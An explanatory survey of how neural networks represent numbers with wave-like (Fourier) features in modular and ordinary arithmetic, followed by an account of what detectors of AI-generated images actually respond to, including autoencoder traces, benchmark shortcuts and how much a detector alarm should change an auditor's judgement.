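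The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its design and training. Nanda and colleagues' networks mostly used three to five, but some trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, used eight or nine. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple one-layer networks without attention used all the available frequencies, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

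Whether a spectrum looks sparse also depends on the order in which a researcher lists the numbers. A 2024 study of modular multiplication reported that the trained networks used all frequencies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that this density comes from the ordering and that the networks use the same algorithm as for addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If a network adds these exponents using a few waves, its spectrum is sparse when the numbers are listed in order of their exponents but spreads over nearly all frequencies when they are listed in the usual order.

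### The clock and the pizza

The experiments so far show which frequencies a network needs, but not how it combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gave both numbers the same weight. The embeddings of both networks formed almost perfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used different algorithms.

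*The Clock and the Pizza* attributes the method of adding angles, which it calls the clock, to the network with ordinary attention. The other network used a method called the pizza, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 9 and 11 all add up to 8 modulo 12. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. Every pair with the sum 8 has its midpoint on the line from 4 to 10, and every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

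The network has to treat opposite directions as the same line, which requires an absolute value. ReLU units can compute this easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The clock algorithm needs products of waves, which attention is well suited to compute because it multiplies its weights by the signals it passes on.

The pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre of the face, although the sums are 8 and 10. This shows up in the scores for a candidate answer c:

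clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The additional factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. The network's accuracy rose from 33 per cent with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because each frequency places different pairs opposite each other. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three circles.

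They then trained networks with attention between these two extremes. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention learned the clock, with wider networks needing stronger attention to switch to the clock. Only about a third of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones had circular embeddings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the conclusion that there are two algorithms. They examined the inputs to the ReLU units, grouped by frequency, in a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong's group. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variation and formed the same disc of midpoints. They then trained hundreds more networks, and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure from those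 with constant attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

This is strong evidence that the two designs share an early step, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depended heavily on a − b in one network and much less in the other. The shared step also fits fairly well with Nanda and colleagues' finding of products of waves, because they examined the outputs of the ReLU units. A ReLU applied to a sum of waves creates products, much as squaring cos x + cos y creates the term 2·cos x·cos y.

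A spectrum of the embeddings could not have settled this dispute, because the embeddings form the same circles in every account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a design that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and it produced a different shape, a torus, from the same kind of waves.

### Removing waves from a language model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found waves in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, although such models learn numbers from ordinary text and their sums do not wrap around. The researchers had trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.7 per cent of unseen questions correctly. The strongest waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is the number of steps after which a wave repeats. A wave with period 2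 separates even from odd numbers, and one with period 10 depends only on the last digit.

Waves with long periods indicate a number's approximate size but not its exact value. For 15 + 93, they favour answers near 108, and the period-10 wave favours answers that end in 8. The nearest other numbers ending in 8 are 98 and 118, which are far enough from 108 for the long waves to rule out.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering the outputs of the model's attention layers and of its MLP layers, which process each position separately. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing either the waves with periods longer than about ten or the shorter ones.

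| Filtered layers | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Removing the long-period waves from the MLP layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, but the model still got the last digit right. Removing the short-period waves from the attention layers caused errors smaller than 6. These kinds of error match the proposed roles of the waves. This is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy alone, since deleting almost anything from a network can make it less accurate.

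The waves came from the earlier training on text. The same architecture trained only on sums, from random weights, had no such peaks. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy and was often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, reached 54 per cent. When the researchers gave it embeddings from a model trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

Zhou and colleagues also asked closed models to add. All the errors that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were multiples of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, because a person who forgets to carry a digit makes the same kind of error.

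### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without training them further. They described the internal state for a number a with the functions

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The straight line and circles together form a generalised helix. To test whether the models use it, researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on one sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the state from a second sum, and measured how much the score of the second sum's answer rose. In GPT-J, the full state raised the score by 8.34, the helix alone by 7.21, the best general summary of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

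The helix also worked well for subtracting 23. It did worse than the general summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably store information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

At the final position, where the model produces its answer, the helix for a + b described the internal state well. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, with MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J building the helix of the sum and later layers reading it. But they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the clock, so a different algorithm could also have placed the sum on a circle, as the dispute over the pizza algorithm illustrates. They suggest that the clock may be one of several methods working together, and the helix of the sum accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'.

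Later work supports the link between waves and arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises research by Štefánik and co-authors, who found that different model families share wave-like representations of numbers and that they could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its output representation follows the waves. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and co-authors that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for questions such as which month comes six months after August. A researcher who expected the mechanism to match the 12-month calendar would have looked for a period of 12 and missed it.

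### Peaks without usable structure

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a peak in the spectrum reveals. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language-trained model they examined, from older methods that only learn word lists to DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, with no model involved. People presumably write round numbers more often, so the counts rise at regular intervals.

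They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read the last digit of a number from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, scored about 0, although its period-10 peak was larger than the transformer's.

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a readout. The Fourier transform adds up evidence from all 1,000 numbers, so it can detect a regular pattern that is much weaker than the other differences between embeddings. A classifier works from one embedding at a time, and those differences can hide the pattern. Averaging the remainders of 1,000 generated images also reveals traces because it combines evidence from many images.

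The readout also depended on what the model could learn from the text. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number usually appears, the peaks remained but the classifier did no better than chance. Adding skip connections made the LSTM's last digits readable. Zhou and colleagues' deletions are therefore much better evidence of a mechanism than the peaks in their spectra.

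The periods 2, 5 and 10 stay the same when the model is retrained or its architecture or optimiser is changed, unlike the frequencies in modular addition. But they come from decimal text, which nearly all language models learn from, so they can't be used to tell one architecture from another.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on sums. Whether the periods were stable depended on the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. With sums of up to nine digits, the model read numbers in blocks of three digits and had to add modulo 1,000 within each block. Both optimisers and both random seeds produced the same peaks. With sums below 1,000, every number was a single unit, and the spectrum changed with the optimiser and the seed. The readable periods also changed with the number base, to 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, while in base 16 the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies.

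## Audits: what detectors of generated images respond to

When a detector flags an image, an auditor might conclude that the image passed through a particular decoder, that a particular model made it, or that what it shows is synthetic. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. If someone sharpens a holiday photograph with a tool built on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the decoder regenerates every pixel, but the scene is still real. Which conclusion is justified depends on which property of the image triggered the detector, and researchers can identify that property by changing one at a time.

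### Photographs that only passed through an autoencoder

Nebioglu and colleagues ran such an experiment with inpainting. The usual method sends the whole photograph through an autoencoder, so the result has generated content in the edited area and pixels redrawn by the decoder everywhere else. They made versions of the images that separate these two changes, saved them all as JPEGs in the same way, and ran the detector that Corvi and colleagues had trained on Latent Diffusion images.

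| Version | Generated content | Redrawn by the decoder | Flagged as fake, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | no | no | 1 |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | 91 |
| Inpainted photograph | yes | yes | 89 |
| Inpainted photograph with the real pixels put back into the edited area | no | yes | 88 |

Replacing all the generated pixels with real ones changed the rate by only one point, so the autoencoder was enough to make the detector flag an image. The detector was also about as accurate on the unedited area alone (94.9 per cent) as on the whole image (94.2 per cent).

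The evidence in the unedited area is mostly spectral. A linear classifier that used only the power spectrum of this area, averaged over directions, reached an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used colour reached 0.61, and one that used texture reached 0.66. The diffusion steps contributed 1.6 per cent of the spectral shift in this area, and the autoencoder contributed nearly all the rest.

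Other detectors also flagged photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder, but we need their false-alarm rates on untouched photographs to interpret this. These rates follow from two published numbers. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags. With equal numbers of real and inpainted images,

false-alarm rate = recall × (1/precision − 1).

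| Detector | Untouched photographs flagged, per cent | Flagged after the autoencoder only, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues' detector | 1 | 91 |
| DDA, trained on photographs and their reconstructions | 3 | 94 |
| C2P-CLIP, built on CLIP | 27 | 68 |
| SPAI, built on a model of real images' spectra | 42 | 61 |

DDA and the detector by Corvi and colleagues respond almost entirely to the autoencoder. The evidence is weaker for SPAI, which flagged 61 per cent of photographs passed through the autoencoder but also 42 per cent of untouched ones, a difference of only 19 points.

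The strength of the trace differs between autoencoders. Nebioglu and colleagues measured how much each one changed the unedited area and compared this with the accuracy of Corvi and colleagues' detector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 changed it most (2.41 on their scale), and the detector was 95.1 per cent accurate. The figures were 2.18 and 91.7 per cent for SDXL, and 1.63 and 88.2 per cent for FLUX.1, whose latent code stores 16 numbers at each position instead of four. If later autoencoders preserve photographs still better, this trace will probably weaken.

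### Recognising one decoder among eight

An auditor who suspects a particular decoder can test for it by passing an image through that decoder's autoencoder and measuring how much the image changes. A decoder can produce only some of all possible images, and one that it has already produced should change very little, much as rounding an already rounded number changes nothing. A photograph straight from a camera should change more.

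Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured this change with DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 vision transformer. Let R(v) be the copy of image v that comes out of the autoencoder, and let φ(v) be the list of numbers that summarises v at some layer of DINOv3. The score is

s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v)))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 2.3 and a cosine of 0.99 gives 4.6, so a high score means that the image barely changed.

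Pandey used images from Synthbuster, a collection in which every generated image comes from a known generator and has a matching real photograph. Pandey compared eight autoencoders on 200 images from each generator. For each pairing of autoencoder and generator, Pandey set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the matching photographs were wrongly flagged as generated. The table gives the percentage of generated images that scored above the threshold when the photographs were cropped to the size of the generated images.

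| Generator | Its own decoder | A near-identical version | The best unrelated autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 100 | 16.5 | 68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 16.5 | 60.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 94.5 | 42 | 81 |
| SDXL | 100 | 30.5 | 8.5 |

After shrinking the photographs instead of cropping them, Pandey identified 95 to 100 per cent of a generator's images with its own decoder and 7 to 26 per cent with near-identical versions. Across both tests, the ranges were 94 to 100 per cent for the exact decoder and 7 to 42 per cent for near-identical versions.

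The near-identical versions have the same layers and strides as the exact decoders. Stable Diffusion 2's decoder, for example, is the decoder of versions 1.3 and 1.4 after further training. This trace therefore depends on the learned weights, whereas the strides determine the positions of the peaks in music. The trace can distinguish two releases with the same architecture, but a company can also change it with a small update.

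Pandey predicted before running the test which decoder would match SDXL, but that decoder caught only 7 per cent of the images. The official release contains two versions of the autoencoder with slightly different weights, and the other version caught all the images. Pandey reports this as an explanation found after the test. An auditor who had tried only the first version would have wrongly ruled out SDXL.

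A match with the wrong autoencoder is also common. SDXL's first autoencoder flagged 81 per cent of the images from Stable Diffusion 2, and OpenAI's public decoder flagged 44 per cent of the images from DALL·E 2, which has no autoencoder of this kind. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies only to photographs, not to images from other generators. A safer method is to run every available autoencoder and choose the one that changes the image least. This picked the right decoder for 94.5 to 100 per cent of the images from the four generators, but it always picks an autoencoder, even if the true one is not among the eight.

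### Shortcuts in benchmarks

Some detectors have learned differences that come from how researchers assembled their data, not from image generation. GenImage, a widely used collection, pairs photographs with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, which use lossy compression, while the generated images are PNG files, which use lossless compression. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that detectors trained on GenImage partly learn to recognise JPEG compression.

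The researchers first applied JPEG compression to the generated images, and the detectors then mistook many of them for photographs. Compression may have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed previously uncompressed face photographs, which have no such traces. A detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, correctly recognised 80 per cent of the photographs before compression, 95 per cent after light compression and 100 per cent after strong compression. Only the JPEG artifacts can explain the improvement.

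Image size was a second shortcut. GenImage's generated images are squares 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels wide, while its photographs vary in size and are typically around 450 pixels wide. The detector first resizes every image to 224 pixels, which roughly halves a typical photograph but shrinks a 256-pixel image by only an eighth. These different amounts of resizing change the spectrum differently, which gives the detector a cue to the original size. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images classified most photographs correctly but failed on those with one side of 100 to 150 pixels.

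When Grommelt and colleagues removed both shortcuts from the training data, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points. The shortcuts had inflated the scores on familiar data and kept the detectors from learning traces that carry over to other generators.

A detector can use an even simpler shortcut on Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. Pandey found that all 14,863 of its real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. Without reading any pixels, a rule that labels every image of any other width as fake catches 99.99 per cent of the fakes with no false alarms.

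A benchmark can contain a shortcut that some detectors don't use. Pandey gave each generated image the size and shape of a randomly chosen real one, which meant resizing and recompressing it. A control set received the same processing but kept the original shapes, to separate the effect of the processing from that of removing the shortcut. The processing lowered detection rates by 5 to 11 points, and removing the shortcut lowered them by at most another 4. The tested detectors first convert every image to a fixed square, which removes most of the information about its width.

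Matching the sizes can introduce its own bias. The photographs in Synthbuster are more than 4,000 pixels wide, and most generated images are much smaller, so a researcher has to shrink or crop the photographs. Shrinking packs more detail into each pixel, while cropping keeps the camera's original pixels but shows only a small part of the scene. With the same generated images, one of Pandey's own detectors beat a competitor by 4.4 points when the photographs were shrunk and trailed it by 9.7 points when they were cropped.

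### Training on photographs and their reconstructions

One way to keep a detector from learning shortcuts is to make the fakes from the real images. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed about 179,000 photographs through the autoencoder of Latent Diffusion and trained a network to tell each photograph x from its copy D(E(x)), where E is the encoder and D is the decoder. Each copy has the same subject, size and proportions as its original, so the network can separate them only by the autoencoder's changes. Because the method skips the slow diffusion steps, it takes about a tenth of the computation needed to generate images.

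Corvi and colleagues trained their detector on fakes that were all 256 pixels wide and photographs, many of which were larger. A program cut a random piece from each image and resized it to 256 pixels. A piece of a 256-pixel fake can only be enlarged, whereas a 400-pixel piece of a photograph gets shrunk. The direction of the resizing therefore helped the detector tell fakes from photographs, and the detector changed its answer when someone saved the same image at another resolution.

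Rajan and colleagues also trained a detector on abstract pictures drawn by a computer program, again paired with their reconstructions. It worked on photographs and realistic generated images, although it had been trained on neither. This is strong evidence that such a detector does not rely on content.

*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the approach and found that a detector trained on one autoencoder's reconstructions detected images from models that use this autoencoder but did poorly on images from other generators. The reconstructions had spectra similar to those of fully generated images, which is expected if the decoder leaves most of the trace.

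The approach removes the shortcuts, but it also trains the detector to label real photographs that have passed through an autoencoder as fake, so an alarm may mean only that an image has been through one. DDA was therefore behaving as trained when it flagged 94 per cent of such photographs in Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment. The result for Corvi and colleagues' detector is more surprising, because the fakes in its training set were all fully generated images, and it still learned to respond to the autoencoder.

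Not every detector learns to respond to the decoder. Pandey trained classifiers on DINOv3's features for photographs and fully generated images. These classifiers flagged only 15 to 25 per cent of photographs that had passed through an autoencoder. Classifiers trained on such autoencoded photographs flagged 98 per cent if they used DINOv3's middle layers and 50 per cent if they used its last layer. The last layer mostly encodes what a picture shows, so a detector built on it may respond to content or style instead.

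Reconstructions are also slightly smoother than their originals, which creates a new shortcut. Pandey therefore added blurred photographs to the training set and labelled them as real. This cut the share of mildly blurred photographs that one detector flagged in a test from 30 to 5 per cent.

On GenImage, with every image re-saved as a JPEG to remove the first shortcut, this detector caught 87.5 per cent of the fakes at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. SimLBR, a classifier on DINOv3's last layer whose training set included 162,000 generated images, caught 85.3 per cent. But the detector trained only on autoencoder copies also caught 84 per cent of the images from BigGAN, which has no autoencoder. Pandey concludes that it responds to other differences as well. An alarm from such a detector therefore does not prove that an autoencoder was involved.

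Ordinary handling weakens the trace considerably. Pandey's trained detectors lost 19 to 27 points when images were shrunk by a quarter and saved as JPEGs, or mildly blurred, while SimLBR lost at most 8. On Chameleon, the detector that had beaten SimLBR on GenImage detected only 34 per cent of the fakes, against 84 per cent for SimLBR. After JPEG compression, Pandey's detectors also flagged 15 to 19 per cent of real photographs as fake, at a threshold that should have given 5 per cent.

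### Learning the spectrum of real photographs

Some researchers model real images instead of the traces that generators leave. Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) take this approach with SPAI, the detector they describe in *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning*. They argue that the spectrum of real photographs changes only slowly, as cameras improve, while every new generator can bring different artifacts.

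SPAI uses a vision transformer trained only on real photographs. During training, either the low or the high frequencies of each photograph were removed, and the network learned to fill them in. It should therefore do this better for photographs than for images with unusual spectra. To test an image, SPAI gives the network the whole image, its low frequencies and its high frequencies, and measures how similar the network's internal representations of the three are at each of 12 layers. A classifier then uses these similarities and a summary of the image's spectral content to classify the image as real or generated.

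Only the first stage of SPAI was trained solely on real images. The classifier learned from 180,000 photographs and 180,000 Latent Diffusion images, so its classifications can depend on what Latent Diffusion images look like. Removing the similarity measurements lowered the average AUC from 0.91 to 0.71, so they still contribute much of SPAI's performance.

In tests on 13 generators, SPAI had the highest average AUC of 13 detectors, at 0.91, and the next best reached 0.855. SPAI did better because it avoided very low scores. Corvi and colleagues' detector scored 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.41 on DALL·E 3, which is worse than guessing, while SPAI scored 0.996 and 0.90 on the same two generators. SPAI's lowest score was 0.76, on Stable Diffusion 3.

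Scores like these also depend on the test images. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (Tariang, Corvi and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly perfect results for Corvi and colleagues' detector on DALL·E 3 images from the social network X. The published results do not explain why this differs from 0.41, but the two tests used different real images for comparison, and images posted on X have usually been compressed again.

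*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) introduced another detector, which measures how poorly a lossless compression program trained on real images predicts an image's pixels. To check for the JPEG shortcut, the paper compares results on compressed and uncompressed photographs. It reports that the detector was unaffected, while some competitors behaved less consistently.

A detector that models real images isn't tied to one generator, but its alarms show only that an image differs from the photographs in its training set. SPAI wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the real images in Nebioglu and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that real images can differ from those photographs too. The benchmark includes street scenes, indoor scenes and celebrity portraits, all saved as JPEGs.

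### Which model made the image

Identifying which model generated an image is harder than identifying its decoder, because different models share decoders. Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 use the same decoder, so Pandey's test cannot tell their images apart, though it matched both sets to that decoder almost perfectly.

Tariang and colleagues found a similar limit in averaged spectra. Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney v5 had very similar peaks, while the peaks of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 differed greatly from each other. Consistent with this, Pandey detected 91 per cent of the Midjourney v5 images using the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2. A shared decoder would explain both results, but Midjourney has not published its architecture, and Pandey draws no conclusion from the match. Using similar peaks to identify the company would have grouped Midjourney with Stable Diffusion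 and attributed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 to different companies.

Classifiers trained to identify which of several known models generated an image do well when the true source is one of those models. In tests by Tariang and colleagues with seven diffusion models, the best methods made few mistakes. They had much more difficulty recognising that an image came from a model outside the known set, and their AUC on this task hardly reached 0.9 for diffusion models. Investigators usually can't be sure that the known set includes every possible source.

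A customer of an image service wants to know only whether the service still runs the model it advertises. A provider could pass an inspection with one model and later switch to a cheaper one. Yao and Juarez (2026) designed a test for this in *FARE*. An auditor first collects 100,000 images from the approved model and trains a network to accept them and reject slightly altered versions. The auditor then sets the threshold so that the network wrongly rejects 1 per cent of new images from the approved model.

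FARE relies on fine detail. The first layer of its network uses filters whose central weight is −1 and whose other weights add up to 1, so an area of constant brightness gives zero. The simplest example is the filter ½, −1, ½. It multiplies a wave that repeats every 20 pixels by about −0.05 and the fastest possible wave, which repeats every two pixels, by −2, so it favours the fast wave by a factor of about 40. FARE's filters are larger, and training sets their weights within this constraint. Removing the constraint cut the share of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions that FARE caught from 93 to 8 per cent.

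The full version of FARE caught more than 99 per cent of images when the replacement was an unrelated model. Among Stable Diffusion versions, its lowest rate was 86 per cent, for a switch from 1.4 to 1.5. These two versions share a decoder, so FARE must respond to something the decoder's weights do not determine, probably fine detail that originates in the diffusion model. Yao and Juarez caution that the network may also use the content of small image patches. A simpler method based on each image's cosine spectrum caught an average of at most 11 per cent in each of their four groups of tests.

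FARE also reacts to changes that do not alter the model's weights. It rejected 81 per cent of the images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated in 10 steps instead of 20. A rejection therefore means that the images no longer match the approved service as a whole, including its settings. It does not show that the provider switched models or acted in bad faith. A service that started compressing its images could also fail. Yao and Juarez did not test commercial services.

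A single image is weak evidence if false alarms have to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, FARE detected 62 per cent of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions when it scored one image, and 98 per cent when it averaged the scores of five images.

### How much an alarm should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare the three claims. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by that of the alternative. After an alarm,

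new odds = old odds × (share flagged if the claim is true) / (share flagged if the alternative is true).

The ratio on the right depends on the alternative, and false-alarm rates usually cover only one, the untouched photograph. The first three rows below use Pandey's test for the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1, with cropped photographs. The last row uses Nebioglu and colleagues' results for Corvi and colleagues' detector.

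| Claim | Alternative | Flagged if the claim is true, per cent | Flagged if the alternative is true, per cent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image passed through this decoder | It is an untouched photograph | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| The image passed through this decoder | It passed through the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2 | 100 | 42 | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 made the image | Stable Diffusion 1.3 made it | 100 | 100 | 1 |
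| Part of the scene is synthetic | It is a real photograph that passed through an autoencoder | 89 | 91 | 1 |

A positive result from Pandey's test is good evidence that an image is not an untouched photograph, but much weaker evidence that it passed through this decoder rather than a closely related one. It cannot show which of the two models made the image. A positive result from Corvi and colleagues' detector does not help to decide whether a scene is synthetic if the photograph might have passed through an autoencoder for another reason. Tariang and colleagues note that AI tools already compress, enhance and enlarge legitimate images, and ask whether such images should still be called fake.

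Even a likelihood ratio of 20 may not be enough if the claim was already unlikely. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploaded images passed through the decoder and the rest are untouched photographs. The test flags all 100, but also 495 photographs, so only 17 per cent of the alarms are correct. An auditor therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate, or further evidence such as the original file, to accuse someone over a single image.

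A detector's failure to flag an image can also be only weak evidence that the image is real. Pandey's detector that caught 34 per cent of Chameleon's fakes missed the other 66 per cent, and by design it passes about 95 per cent of real images. If it doesn't flag a web image, the odds that the image is generated are therefore multiplied by 0.66/0.95, or about 0.7. If half the images in a collection were generated, an unflagged image would still have a 41 per cent chance of being generated.
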